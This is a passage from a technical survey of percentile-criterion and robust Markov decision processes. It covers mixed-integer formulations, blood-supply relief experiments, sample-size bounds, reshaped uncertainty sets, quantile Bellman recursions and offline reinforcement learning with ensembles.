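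$$\max_{D}\ \max_{\pi}\ \min_{k\notin D}\ R(\pi,\theta_k)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_{k\in D}\lambda_k\le\epsilon ,$$

where $D$ is the set of models the planner drops.

With 20 models, there are 190 pairs to consider. If epsilon is below 0.05, including zero, the planner can't drop any model because dropping even one would exceed the allowance. The problem is then max-min over all 20.

For a fixed policy, the planner can simply drop the two models with the lowest returns. But each policy has its own worst models, so the planner has to choose the policy and the dropped models together. The number of possible sets to drop also grows quickly, from about 75 million sets of five with 100 equally likely models and epsilon 0.05 to about $10^{85}$ sets of 50 with 1,000 models. Even after the set is chosen, the remaining max-min problem is NP-hard in general, because a list of models is usually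 not rectangular.

### The mixed-integer programme

Meraklı and Küçükyavuz put both choices into one optimisation problem. They work with costs and mark the models they keep; the version below uses rewards and marks the models dropped. It has four kinds of variable:

- $w(s,a)$ is 1 if the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and 0 otherwise.
- $d_k$ is 1 if the planner drops model $k$, and 0 otherwise.
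- $v_k(s)$ is the policy's return from state $s$ under model $k$.
- $y$ is the guaranteed level.

The planner maximises $y$ subject to

$$\begin{aligned}
&\sum_a w(s,a)=1 &&\text{for every } s,\\
&\sum_k \lambda_k d_k\le\epsilon,\\
&y\le\sum_s p_0(s)\,v_k(s)+M d_k &&\text{for every } k,\\
&v_k(s)\le r_k(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_k(s,a,s')\,v_k(s')+M_k(s)\big(1-w(s,a)\big) &&\text{for every } k,s,a,
\end{aligned}$$

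with every $w(s,a)$ and $d_k$ equal to 0 or 1.

The first constraint selects one action per state, and the second limits the total probability of the dropped models to epsilon. The third prevents $y$ from exceeding the policy's return under any model the planner keeps. If model $k$ is dropped ($d_k=1$), the large constant $M$ makes its constraint so loose that it has no effect.

The last constraint is the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, written as an inequality. It applies to the chosen action, where $w(s,a)=1$, and $M_k(s)$ is large enough that it has no effect for the others. The values $v_k$ differ between models, but $w$ does not, so the planner must use the same policy in all of them. For 1,000 models, 16 states and five actions, the programme has 1,080 binary variables, 16,000 value variables and 80,000 of these constraints.

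A solver first lets the binary variables take fractional values, which gives an upper bound on $y$, and then fixes them one after another. If $M$ and $M_k(s)$ are much larger than necessary, a small fraction is enough to switch off a constraint, and the bound is nearly useless. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz therefore solve two ordinary MDPs for each model beforehand to find the best and worst policies. The difference between the two values at $s$ is a safe choice for $M_k(s)$.

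These preliminary solutions also settle some of the $d_k$. Suppose the planner already has a policy that guarantees a return of 50. If no policy can return 50 under some model, that model will fall below the optimal level, so the planner can drop it. If every policy returns more under some model than the highest level any policy could guarantee, the planner has no reason to drop that model.

### Deterministic and randomised policies

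The programme covers only deterministic policies, but randomising can help here, as it did with Gaussian rewards. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz's example has one state, two actions and two equally likely models. Under one model the first action costs 0 per period and the second costs 2, and under the other the costs are reversed. At epsilon 0.1 the planner can't drop either model, so either action alone has a guaranteed cost of $2/(1-\gamma)$. Choosing the action by coin toss each period halves the expected cost to $1/(1-\gamma)$ under both models.

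Allowing fractions in $w$ makes the problem much harder. The Bellman constraint then averages over actions, which multiplies $w(s,a)$ by $v_k(s')$, and both are unknown. This makes the problem nonconvex, and most solvers can guarantee only a local optimum. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz bound the true optimum by replacing each product with a new variable and a few linear inequalities, known as McCormick envelopes. These are exact when $w$ is 0 or 1 but loose in between.

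In Meraklı and Küçükyavuz's disaster-relief experiment, randomising lowered the guaranteed cost by at most 0.65% in the instances where the solver finished within an hour. Those solutions were only local optima, so larger gains may be possible. The bounds rule out a gain of more than 3% in 149 of 225 instances, but for one problem size they would allow nearly 20%. One likely reason for the small gains is that the actions in this problem are quantities. A planner deciding between sending no vehicles and sending two can send one, which has much the same effect as choosing between them at random. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz recommend deterministic policies for relief work anyway, because it would be hard to justify ordering a random amount of blood when stocks are nearly exhausted.

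### Blood supplies for disaster relief

In the experiment, a blood centre that supports relief operations decides every week how many collection vehicles to send to distant areas. Each vehicle brings in 20 packs at a cost. The centre also pays for storage, shortages and discarded packs. The state is the number of packs in stock, in batches of ten up to a capacity of 50, 100 or 150, which gives 6, 11 or 16 states. The centre can send at most two, three or four vehicles, which gives three, four or five actions.

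The centre does not know the average weekly demand (between 30 and 130 packs), the average weekly donations (20 to 80), or how long packs last after they arrive (one to six weeks). A model is one random draw of these three numbers. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz used 50 to 1,000 equally likely models, a discount factor of 0.99, five random instances of each size and a one-hour limit per instance. The table shows some of their average solution times at epsilon 0.05, excluding the preliminary calculations.

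| Models | States | Actions | Average time | Unsolved after an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 3 | 0.5 s | 0 of 5 |
| 50 | 11 | 5 | 1,372 s | 0 of 5 |
| 100 | 16 | 5 | 3,600 s | 5 of 5 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 3 | 74 s | 0 of 5 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 3 | 211 s | 0 of 5 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 5 | 3,600 s | 5 of 5 |

The difficulty of solving these problems depends more on the number of possible policies than on the number of models. With three actions and 11 states, the solver handled 1,000 models in under four minutes, but with five actions and 16 states it could not finish with 100. For the unsolved instances at these sizes, it still produced a policy whose cost was provably within about 5% to 6% of the best possible. The preparatory steps raised the number of instances solved from 60 to 146 out of 225.

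Meraklı and Küçükyavuz compared the percentile policy with a policy optimal for a single model with average parameters. The savings below are reductions in the guaranteed cost.

| Epsilon | Unsolved after an hour | Average saving | Largest average saving for any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 225 | 2.3% | 14.4% |
| 0.05 | 79 of 225 | 3.8% | 22.9% |
| 0.1 | 109 of 225 | 3.8% | 23.9% |

The solver almost always finished when epsilon was zero, because it only had to find a policy. In the other cases it also had to choose which models to drop, and that choice made them slow.

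The saving is smaller relative to the policy that minimises the average cost over all the models. At epsilon 0.05 it averaged 2.4% with 50 or 100 models and 1.3% with 250 or 500. For a few of the larger sizes at epsilon 0.1, the average-cost policy had the lower guaranteed cost, because the solver ran out of time before finding a good percentile policy. So more of the benefit comes from considering several models than from the percentile criterion.

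Better forecasts could help more than better optimisation. If the centre learned the true parameters before choosing its policy, the guaranteed cost would fall by a further 4.8% on average at epsilon 0.05 and 9.0% at epsilon 0.1.

One instance with five models shows how the policy changes with epsilon. At epsilon zero, the centre sends four vehicles whenever stock falls to 10 packs and three when stock is between 10 and 20. At epsilon 0.4, the optimisation may ignore two of the five models, and the centre sends three vehicles when it has no stock, one when it has up to 20 packs, and none otherwise.

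In both policies the number of vehicles never rises as the stock rises. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz found the same pattern throughout and tried imposing it as a constraint. At epsilon 0.05 the restricted problem took about ten minutes on average, and in almost every instance its policies were at least as good as the best found with the full programme. They could not prove that an optimal policy always has this form, but the constraint is an obvious first thing to try on a similar stocking problem.

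### Splitting the problem by model

If each model could have its own policy, the planner could solve each one separately as an ordinary MDP, which is easy. Only the requirement to use the same policy in every model links them. Two groups have used this fact for problems with a fixed number of periods, where the policy may also depend on time.

Adulyasak and colleagues first allow each model its own policy and penalise differences between the policies. They solve each model separately, raise or lower the penalties according to how the policies differ, and repeat. In each round they also test every model's policy on all the other models and keep the best policy found so far. Their criterion is a variant of the twin problem: they maximise the share of models under which the policy reaches, say, 80% of the best return possible in that model. Under the percentile criterion, a model in which every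 policy does badly is a natural one for the planner to give up, but under this criterion the target for that model is correspondingly low and may still be reachable.

The experiments used rescue problems in grids of 15 to 25 cells, with ten periods and up to 25 models. The method's policies usually met the target in more models than a policy based on average parameters did, although the advantage narrowed as the number of models grew. No exact solutions were available for comparison under this criterion. When the objective was average return instead, the method came within 12% of the optimum. Its running time grew linearly with the number of models, while an exact mixed-integer programme's grew exponentially.

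In *Decomposition Methods for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Models*, Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues search for an exact solution by fixing the shared policy one action at a time. They first solve every model separately. Then they pick a state in one period and open a branch for each action that all the models might share there. Within each branch, they solve the models separately again with that action fixed. No shared policy in the branch can do better in any model than the best policy for that model alone, so the separate returns give an upper bound on the value of any shared policy in the branch. If the bound is below the value of a shared policy already found, they discard the branch. For an average over models, the bound is the average of the separate returns. For the percentile criterion, it would be their epsilon-quantile.

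They tested this on 480 versions of Delage and Mannor's machine-replacement problem, with four or eight states, actions and periods and 5 to 20 models. When the goal was to maximise the average return, their method solved 409 to within 1% of the optimum within five minutes. A commercial solver given the full mixed-integer programme solved 50, all cases where the policy for average parameters was already good enough. The method's worst-case running time is proportional to the number of models but exponential in the number of states times the number of periods. With four states, four periods and four actions there are 4.3 billion deterministic policies, and doubling either the states or the periods squares that number.

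### How many sampled models are enough

If experts supplied the list, the guarantee covers only the models on it. If the models are draws from a posterior, the planner wants a guarantee for the whole posterior. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz note that sampling gives reliable approximations when the sample is large enough, but they do not say how large. They also measured their savings on the same models they used to choose the policies.

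As with plans based on estimates, a search over policies using sampled models favours those that happen to suit the sample. Suppose there are 50 policies, and each misses a target under 20% of all models, independently of the others. A given policy reaches the target in all of ten sampled models with probability $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. The probability that at least one of the 50 does so is 99.7%, and a planner who picks that policy will believe it never misses the target.

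We can bound this effect by counting policies. Take a planner who protects every sampled model and promises the lowest return in the sample. For one fixed policy, the true probability of falling short exceeds epsilon only if all $N$ draws missed the worst epsilon of the distribution, which has probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^N$. With $K$ candidate policies, the probability that this happens to any of them is at most $K(1-\epsilon)^N$. To keep it below $\eta$, it is enough to have

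$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(K/\eta)}{-\ln(1-\epsilon)} .$$

For epsilon 0.05 and 99% confidence ($\eta=0.01$), a single policy chosen in advance needs 90 models. The largest version of the blood-centre problem has $5^{16}$ deterministic policies, about 150 billion, and needs 592. If the planner considers only the 4,845 policies that never send more vehicles when stock is higher, 256 models are enough. The sample size grows with the logarithm of the number of policies, so doubling the number of states only about doubles the sample. Epsilon matters more, since lowering it to 0.01 raises the requirement for the full problem to 3,021 models, three times as many as in Meraklı and Küçükyavuz's largest instances.

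A worst case over a sample is thus a chance constraint for the full distribution, and is usually much milder than the worst case over the support. In the Dirichlet(10,10,1) example, the lowest return of the risky action among 1,000 sampled models is typically about −0.13, while its true worst case is −1.

A planner with a larger sample can drop some models, but fewer than a fraction epsilon of them. With 1,000 draws and a true epsilon of 0.05, the same counting argument, applied to the binomial distribution, allows the planner to drop only 7 models for the full blood-centre problem and 21 for the restricted one, rather than 50. These limits are conservative because the argument treats every policy as a separate chance to be misled, although similar policies tend to fail under the same models.

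There are infinitely many randomised policies, so they need a different argument. When only the rewards are uncertain, the max-min problem over sampled rewards is a linear programme in the occupancy measure. For convex problems of this kind, the required sample size depends on the number of free variables. The earlier one-state example with two actions has two free variables (the share of the first action and the level $y$), and 130 sampled reward vectors are enough for epsilon 0.05 with 99% confidence. When the transitions are uncertain, the problem is not convex in the policy, so this result does not apply.

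Checking the policy afterwards is easier in practice. The planner chooses a policy using as many models as the solver can handle, then evaluates it on a fresh sample, which can easily contain 10,000 models. Because the planner did not use the fresh sample to choose the policy, the share of fresh models in which the policy falls short is an unbiased estimate of the true probability. If the true probability is 0.05, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 fresh models and 0.2 with 10,000. A planner who adjusts the policy after seeing the result needs another fresh sample for the next check.

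## Robust MDPs as a safe substitute

The percentile problem is hard largely because the planner has to decide which models to leave unprotected. Most later work avoids that decision by choosing an uncertainty set that contains the true transition probabilities with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, solving the robust MDP for that set, and reporting the worst-case return as the guaranteed level. If the set is rectangular, dynamic programming finds the policy quickly. The reported level is safe, but it can be far below the return that the same policy could guarantee with probability $1-\epsilon$.

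### The coverage argument

Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the uncertainty set, $\hat\pi$ the best policy against it, and $\hat y$ that policy's worst-case return over $\mathcal{P}$. Whenever the true transition probabilities $P$ lie in $\mathcal{P}$, the policy returns at least $\hat y$, because $\hat y$ is the minimum over the whole set. Therefore

$$\Pr\big(R(\hat\pi,P)\ge\hat y\big)\ \ge\ \Pr(P\in\mathcal{P})\ \ge\ 1-\epsilon .$$

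The pair $(\hat\pi,\hat y)$ thus satisfies Delage and Mannor's constraint, so $\hat y$ cannot exceed the best guaranteed level $y^*$. Behzadian and colleagues point out that the argument requires no assumption about the shape of the set.

The converse fails, because a policy can do well under models outside the set. In the Dirichlet(10,10,1) example, the risky action's exact level at epsilon 0.2 is 0.153, its return when the bad outcome has probability 7.7%. A set containing a single model with that 7.7% probability would give the same level for this action, even though the set has posterior probability zero.

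Such a tiny set would be unsafe if the planner had other actions that happened to do well under that one model. A set is safe if, for every policy the planner might choose, it contains a model under which that policy returns no more than its own epsilon-quantile. Such a set may contain the true model with probability far below $1-\epsilon$, as the small ellipsoid for Gaussian rewards did.

Rectangular sets are especially conservative when many states have uncertain parameters. Suppose a process passes through ten states in turn, with negligible discounting, and the expected gain in each state depends on that state's unknown transition probabilities. These gains have independent Gaussian posteriors with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. Their total has mean 10 and standard deviation 0.32, so its guaranteed level at epsilon 0.05 is 9.48.

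To build a rectangular set, the planner usually divides epsilon equally among the states, so that each state's true gain falls below its own limit with probability at most 0.005. Each limit is 2.58 standard deviations below the mean. The worst case over the set is 7.42, which is eight standard deviations below the mean of the total. Dividing epsilon barely lowers this figure, since limits that all hold together with probability exactly 95% would give 7.43. Nearly all the loss comes from assuming that all ten states are at their limits at once.

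However, the planner could report 9.48 instead of 7.42 by estimating the chosen policy's quantile from fresh posterior draws. An oversized set then does harm only if it leads the planner to choose a worse policy.

### Confidence regions and credible regions

In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) use a recorded history of states and actions to construct a confidence region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability. They then find the policy with the best worst case over that region. Their method requires solving conic programmes of moderate size.

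A confidence region gives a frequentist guarantee, in which the true model is fixed and the data vary. If many planners collected separate data sets from the same system and each followed the procedure, at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of them would get a return no lower than the level they had reported. This holds whatever the true model is and needs no prior. A credible region gives a Bayesian guarantee, in which the probability is over models given the observed data. Only the Bayesian version satisfies the percentile criterion under the posterior.

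Whether the guarantee is Bayesian or frequentist also affects how much of a large uncertainty set's size is unnecessary. A Bayesian planner needs a bound only for the chosen policy. In the frequentist version, the same random data determine both the policy and the set, so a bound that is valid for one policy fixed in advance is not enough. If the set contains the true model, its bounds hold for every policy, including the one chosen from the data.

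Behzadian and colleagues derive frequentist sets from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an observed frequency can differ from the true probability. The sets are easy to compute but large. In the Dirichlet example, the planner had seen each of the two good outcomes nine times and had never seen the bad one. At 95% confidence, the inequality allows each probability to differ from its observed frequency by up to 0.365. The worst-case return of the risky action is then −0.21, compared with a Bayesian level of 0.076 under the uniform prior.

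Most of that gap comes from Hoeffding's inequality, not from the frequentist guarantee. If the true probability of the bad outcome were above 15.3%, the chance of never seeing it in 18 trials would be below 5%. The planner can therefore report a level of 0.058 with 95% confidence and no prior. To show that the risky action beats the safe action's 0.1, the planner would need 24 observations without a bad outcome using this exact calculation, or 167 using Hoeffding's inequality. The exact calculation is this simple only because a single probability matters.

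### The span of an uncertainty set

Behzadian and colleagues ask which of the sets that contain the true model with the required probability loses the least return. They show that a set's width in one direction matters more than its volume, which earlier constructions minimised.

Take a state-action pair $(s,a)$ and let $z$ be the vector of values of its possible next states, each made up of the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the robust value of the state reached. The span of the set $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ along $z$ is the largest difference in expected value between two of its members:

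$$\beta_{s,a}=\max_{p_1,p_2\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}(p_1-p_2)^\top z .$$

If the set contains the true transitions with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ and epsilon is below one half, the lost performance satisfies

$$0\ \le\ y^*-\hat y\ \le\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{s,a}\beta_{s,a}.$$

The lower bound follows from the coverage argument. For the upper bound, suppose the true transitions are in the set. In each period, the expected value under the true transitions exceeds the worst case by at most the largest span. Summed over all periods with discounting, the excess is at most the largest span divided by $1-\gamma$. Therefore, with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, no policy returns more than $\hat y$ plus that amount. If $y^*$ were above this limit, the best percentile policy would have to exceed the limit with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. This is impossible, because the two events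 contradict each other, yet they would have to overlap since each has a probability above one half.

The bound is a weak estimate of the actual loss. In the Dirichlet example, a standard set with 80% coverage has a span of about 0.25, so at $\gamma=0.9$ the bound on the loss is 2.5, twice the range of possible returns. The maximum also includes actions that no sensible policy would take. The bound is more useful for choosing the shape of a set, which should be narrow in the direction that changes the value and can be wide in other directions.

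### Reshaping the set

These sets are balls around the posterior mean $\bar p$, with a weight $w_i$ for each possible next state and a budget $\psi$ that sets the size. A weighted $L_1$ set contains the probability vectors with $\sum_i w_i|p_i-\bar p_i|\le\psi$, and a weighted $L_\infty$ set contains those with $\max_i w_i|p_i-\bar p_i|\le\psi$. The standard sets use equal weights. A larger weight keeps the corresponding probability closer to its mean.

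The algorithm has four steps:

1. Solve the MDP for the mean transitions to get approximate values $z$.
2. Find the smallest budget with which equal-weight sets have the required coverage.
3. For each state-action pair, choose the weights that minimise an upper bound on the span.
4. Compute the budgets again, because changing the weights changes the coverage.

The best weights are proportional to $|z_i-\lambda|$ for an $L_1$ set and to the cube root of $|z_i-\lambda|$ for an $L_\infty$ set, where $\lambda$ is a reference value such as the midpoint of the range or the median. Next states with unusually high or low values therefore get large weights.

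To find each budget, the planner draws models from the posterior and measures their distances from the mean. It sets the budget to the distance that all but a fraction $\epsilon/(SA)$ of the draws stay within, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. With 50 states, five actions and $\epsilon = 0.05$, this fraction is 0.0002, so with 5,000 or fewer draws the budget is just the largest distance in the sample. Behzadian and colleagues acknowledge that dividing $\epsilon$ this way becomes impractical for large problems.

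They illustrate the method with the Dirichlet(10,10,1) example at 80% confidence, where they report that the standard set guarantees a return of −0.06 and the reshaped set 0.16. The gap arises because the standard set is a ball. Most of the uncertainty is about which of the two good outcomes will occur, which does not affect the return because both yield 0.25. The ball must still be large enough to cover that uncertainty, which makes it equally wide in the direction of the bad outcome.

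The printed figure of 0.16 is slightly too high, because by the coverage argument no set that contains at least 80% of the posterior can guarantee more than the exact percentile of 0.153. This is possibly because the budgets come from posterior samples. With 100 draws, an estimated 20% quantile of the return has a standard error of about 0.012, enough to account for both 0.16 and the 0.17 that Lobo, Zick and colleagues print for the exact percentile in the same example. But sampling error cannot be the whole explanation, because the weights and budget that Behzadian and colleagues print for the reshaped set give a guaranteed level of 0.084 with the $L_1$ norm and 0.058 with the $L_\infty$ norm. They offer no explanation for the 0.16.

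The benefit of reshaping survives a recalculation with sets that each contain 80% of the posterior:

| Uncertainty set | Guaranteed level |
|---|---|
| Standard ball | about 0 |
| $L_1$ ball with weights in the ratio 0.25 : 0.25 : 1 | about 0.08 |
| $L_\infty$ ball with nearly all the weight on the bad outcome | 0.135 |
| All models with a bad-outcome probability of at most 7.7% | 0.153 |

The choice of $\lambda$ matters more in this example than Behzadian and colleagues found in their preliminary tests. The weights 0.25, 0.25 and 1 correspond to $\lambda=0$. Setting $\lambda$ to the midpoint of the rewards, −0.375, would leave the $L_1$ set unchanged because the midpoint is equally far from all three rewards. Setting it to the median, 0.25, puts all the weight on the bad outcome. Even then, the ball falls short of the exact percentile because it is symmetric and excludes some models for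 being too favourable. The last set in the table has no limit on the favourable side.

### Results on five benchmark problems

The experiments covered five problems with between six and about 200 states: machine replacement, control of a growing population, inventory management, balancing a pole on a moving cart, and RiverSwim, in which a swimmer tries to reach the far end of a river. The table shows the loss at epsilon 0.05. The loss is the gap between the guaranteed level and the best return under the mean transitions, divided by the absolute value of that return. If the best return is 100, a loss of 0.25 means a guaranteed level of 75.

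| Problem | Bayesian, standard $L_1$ | Bayesian, reshaped $L_1$ | Frequentist, standard $L_1$ | Frequentist, reshaped $L_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Machine replacement | 1.56 | 0.41 | 5.83 | 1.05 |
| Population growth | 5.24 | 1.84 | 5.66 | 5.55 |
| Inventory | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Cart and pole | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Reshaping reduced the Bayesian loss by a factor of 2.8 on average (geometric mean) and the frequentist loss by a factor of 1.6. It hardly helped in the inventory problem, and the frequentist guarantee barely changed in two of the five problems.

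Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable, since no method can guarantee the return under the mean transitions. The experiment cannot show how much of the loss this accounts for, because the true optimum $y^*$ is unknown. The experiment also compares the levels each method reports, which depend on both the quality of the policy and the tightness of the bound. A planner who re-estimates the level by simulation benefits only from the better policy.

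### Quantiles inside the Bellman equation

Lobo, Zick and colleagues dispense with an explicit set. For each state and action, their method looks at the distribution of the next-step value over the posterior and takes its quantile at a level $\alpha$:

$$v(s)=\max_a\ Q_\alpha\Big[\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big)\Big].$$

Here $Q_\alpha$ is the $\alpha$-quantile when $P$ varies over the posterior, and $r(s,a,s')$ is the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Repeated updates converge at the usual rate $\gamma$. In practice, the planner draws a sample of models once. At each update, it computes the next-step value under every model, sorts these values and takes the one at the $\alpha$-quantile. If the posterior is Gaussian, the quantile is the mean of the next-step value minus a multiple of its standard deviation.

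Setting $\alpha=\epsilon/S$ gives a guarantee on the whole policy. Let $v$ be the values that the method assigns to a fixed deterministic policy. In each state $s$, the next-step value under the true transitions is at least $v(s)$ except with probability $\epsilon/S$, so by a union bound this holds in all $S$ states together with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. When it does, Bellman updates with the true transitions never lower $v$. Repeated updates converge to the policy's true return, which is therefore at least as high as the method's value.

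Using epsilon itself in every state would not be safe. The two independent projects from earlier each lose 1 with probability 4%. At level 0.05 each has a quantile of 0, so the recursion would give 0 for the total, although the probability of a loss is 7.8%. At level 0.025 each quantile is −1, so the recursion gives −2, but the exact quantile of the total is −1. Such errors are to be expected, because Benyamine and colleagues showed that no Bellman equation reproduces a quantile in general.

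The method is equivalent to a robust MDP whose uncertainty sets depend on the value function. For each state-action pair, the set contains all transition probabilities whose expected next-step value is at least the quantile. In the Dirichlet example, this is the set in the last row of the earlier table, so the quantile method gives exactly 0.153.

A credible region has to contain the true model whatever the value function, so it must be larger than the quantile sets. Lobo, Zick and colleagues prove that, with plenty of data, any credible region must extend at least $\sqrt{\chi^2_{S-1}}/z$ times as far as the quantile sets in some direction, where $\chi^2_{S-1}$ and $z$ are the $1-\alpha$ quantiles of the chi-squared and standard normal distributions. At $\alpha=0.05$, the ratio is 1.9 for five states and 5.0 for fifty. The theorem does not establish that this direction affects the return,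 and reshaping the region aims to put the excess in directions that don't.

With several uncertain states, the quantile method shares the main weakness of rectangular sets. In the ten-state example it also gives 7.42, because it adds up ten separate low quantiles. Lobo, Zick and colleagues say its main limitation is that it does not account for correlations between states and actions. The quantiles are also hard to estimate by sampling. With 50 states and epsilon 0.05, the method needs the 0.001 quantile in each state, which is just the lowest value in a sample of 1,000 models.

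Their experiments provide a more direct test than comparing reported bounds. They trained policies on one group of posterior models and measured the 5% quantile of returns on a separate group. The two population problems differ in the number of posterior samples.

| Method | RiverSwim | Inventory | Population, small | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile Bellman equation | 68.5 | 458 | −3,102 | −4,577 |
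| Reshaped $L_1$ set | 67.9 | 454 | −5,290 | −5,408 |
| Standard $L_1$ set | 67.3 | 370 | −5,615 | −6,013 |
| Soft-robust method | 61.8 | 461 | −3,647 | −6,933 |
| Reshaped Hoeffding set | 50.8 | 0 | −8,640 | −9,164 |

The quantile method was clearly better than the credible regions in the small population problem, but in RiverSwim its lead was well within the margin of error of about 5. The soft-robust method, which Lobo, Zick and colleagues describe as maximising average return, did slightly better in the inventory problem. It also did better in RiverSwim and the larger population problem at epsilon 0.3, where a cautious method has less to offer because the planner accepts a 30% risk of falling short. The policies based on Hoeffding's inequality were so cautious that they earned nothing in the inventory problem.

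### Linking the states again

The obvious remedy for the ten-state example is an uncertainty set that does not let every state take its worst value at once. A joint ellipsoid that contains the ten gains with probability 95% has a radius of 4.28 standard deviations. Its worst-case total is 8.65, which closes about 60% of the gap from 7.42 to 9.48.

Sets of this kind arise naturally from data. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that a joint confidence region around the maximum-likelihood estimate, the parameter values that make the observed data most probable, is inherently non-rectangular. The set is also non-rectangular when a few hidden factors drive the transitions in many states.

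The difficulty is computational. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example with two states and one action in which a single inequality ties the two rows of transition probabilities together. It also cites Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem's proof that evaluating one policy remains NP-hard when such a set is a convex polytope. Grand-Clément covers families of sets that lie between the two extremes. One family, named after the saying that lightning does not strike twice, limits how many parameters can deviate from their usual values.

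### Offline reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from a fixed data set and cannot test actions in the environment. The planner is in this situation throughout, but current work often uses continuous states and neural networks, and the exact posterior then cannot be computed. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) treats the posterior over high-dimensional dynamics as intractable and approximates it with an ensemble of separately trained networks that each predict the next state. The ensemble in effect replaces the posterior with a finite list of models.

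*Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) optimises the policy against the worst plausible transitions instead of a single learned model. According to the paper, rectangular uncertainty sets can be too conservative in high-dimensional problems.

Delage has returned to the subject in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026), which puts the uncertainty set around Q-values instead of transition probabilities. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and following the policy from then on. An existing method, SAC-N, trains $N$ networks to estimate these values and uses the lowest estimate for each action. The paper shows that this is the worst case over a box-shaped uncertainty set, in which every action can have its lowest value at once. The box has the same flaw across the actions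 in one state that rectangular sets have across states.

They replace the box with either the convex hull of the networks' estimates, which contains all their weighted averages, or an ellipsoid. The worst case over the ellipsoid is the policy's mean value minus a multiple of its standard deviation, the same form as for Gaussian rewards. In most of the experiments, the ellipsoid contains 90% of the estimates. When data were scarce in the two small test problems, this ellipsoid did better on average than one containing all the estimates, probably because it leaves out networks with extreme estimates.

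The experiments varied the amount of data and the risk attitude of the policy that collected it, because a cautious policy rarely tries the riskier actions. The table shows average scores for the smallest data sets, scaled so that a reference policy scores 100.

| Problem | Box (SAC-N) | Ellipsoid, 90% | Policy that collected the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine replacement | 84 | 90 | 93 |
| RiverSwim | 47 | 60 | 5 |
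| Cart and pole | 76 | 79 | 90 |
| Lunar lander | 69 | 97 | 89 |

The ellipsoid was better in every problem when data were scarce. With 100 times as much data, the two methods were within one point of each other except in the lunar-lander problem, where the ellipsoid led 104 to 98. In machine replacement and cart-and-pole, however, the policy that collected the smallest data sets scored higher than the policies either method produced from that data.

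To avoid training many networks, Chenreddy and Delage also use a single network that outputs the mean and covariance of the Q-values. It performed about as well with much less computation, and it ranked among the top three methods on each of five Atari games. The ellipsoid's radius then comes from a chi-squared distribution, as in a joint confidence region for all the actions' values. With four actions and 90% coverage, the radius is 2.79 standard deviations, while a Gaussian bound for one fixed policy would need only 1.28.

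These methods have the same form as the robust substitute but lack its guarantee. The 90% refers to the spread of the networks' estimates, which is not guaranteed to contain the true values with probability 90%. The scores are average returns, so they do not measure how often a policy falls below a promised level. Chenreddy and Delage leave finite-sample guarantees to future work.

Quantiles are also used in online learning, where the agent keeps collecting data as it acts. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) puts a posterior quantile inside the Bellman equation and updates the posterior with new observations, so the degree of caution changes as the agent learns. As in the method of Lobo, Zick and colleagues, the quantile applies at each step and generally differs from the quantile of the whole return.

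For problems with at most a few hundred states and a credible posterior, a planner can compute a policy with reshaped sets or the quantile recursion and then measure its guaranteed level on fresh posterior draws. With neural networks, the planner can run the same check only against the learned ensemble, so the check will miss any error that all the networks share.

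## When the distribution is only partly known

The percentile criterion requires a probability distribution over the parameters, which the planner has to estimate or assume. For example, the planner may estimate the mean and covariance of the rewards and assume that the rewards are Gaussian. If that assumption is wrong, the return may fall below the guaranteed level more often than epsilon allows.

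A distributionally robust planner names a family $\mathcal{D}$ of possible distributions and requires the chance constraint to hold for all of them:

$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\ y\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \inf_{F\in\mathcal{D}}\ \Pr_F\big(R(\pi,\theta)\ge y\big)\ \ge\ 1-\epsilon .$$

If $\mathcal{D}$ contains one distribution, this is Delage and Mannor's problem. If $\mathcal{D}$ contains every distribution on a set $\Theta$, the problem becomes worst-case optimisation. For each parameter value in $\Theta$, one of these distributions puts all its probability on that value, so the return has to reach $y$ everywhere on $\Theta$, whatever $\epsilon$ is.

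The robust substitute with a credible region lies between the two. Suppose the planner knows only that a set $C$ contains the true parameters with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. The worst-case return over $C$ is then a safe level, by the coverage argument. No higher level is safe, because all the probability could be on the worst point of $C$. Max-min over $C$ is therefore exactly right for a planner who knows nothing else, and it gives up return only if the planner knows more.

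### Known mean and covariance

Nguyen, Lisser and Singh (2022), in *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes*, study random rewards with known transitions. Their simplest family contains every reward distribution with mean $\bar r$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The planner then solves

$$\max_{\mu\in\mathcal{M}}\ \ \bar r^\top\mu-\kappa\,\sqrt{\mu^\top\Sigma\,\mu},\qquad \kappa=\sqrt{\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}} .$$

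This is the same second-order cone program as for Gaussian rewards, with $\kappa$ in place of the normal quantile $z$, so it is no harder to solve.

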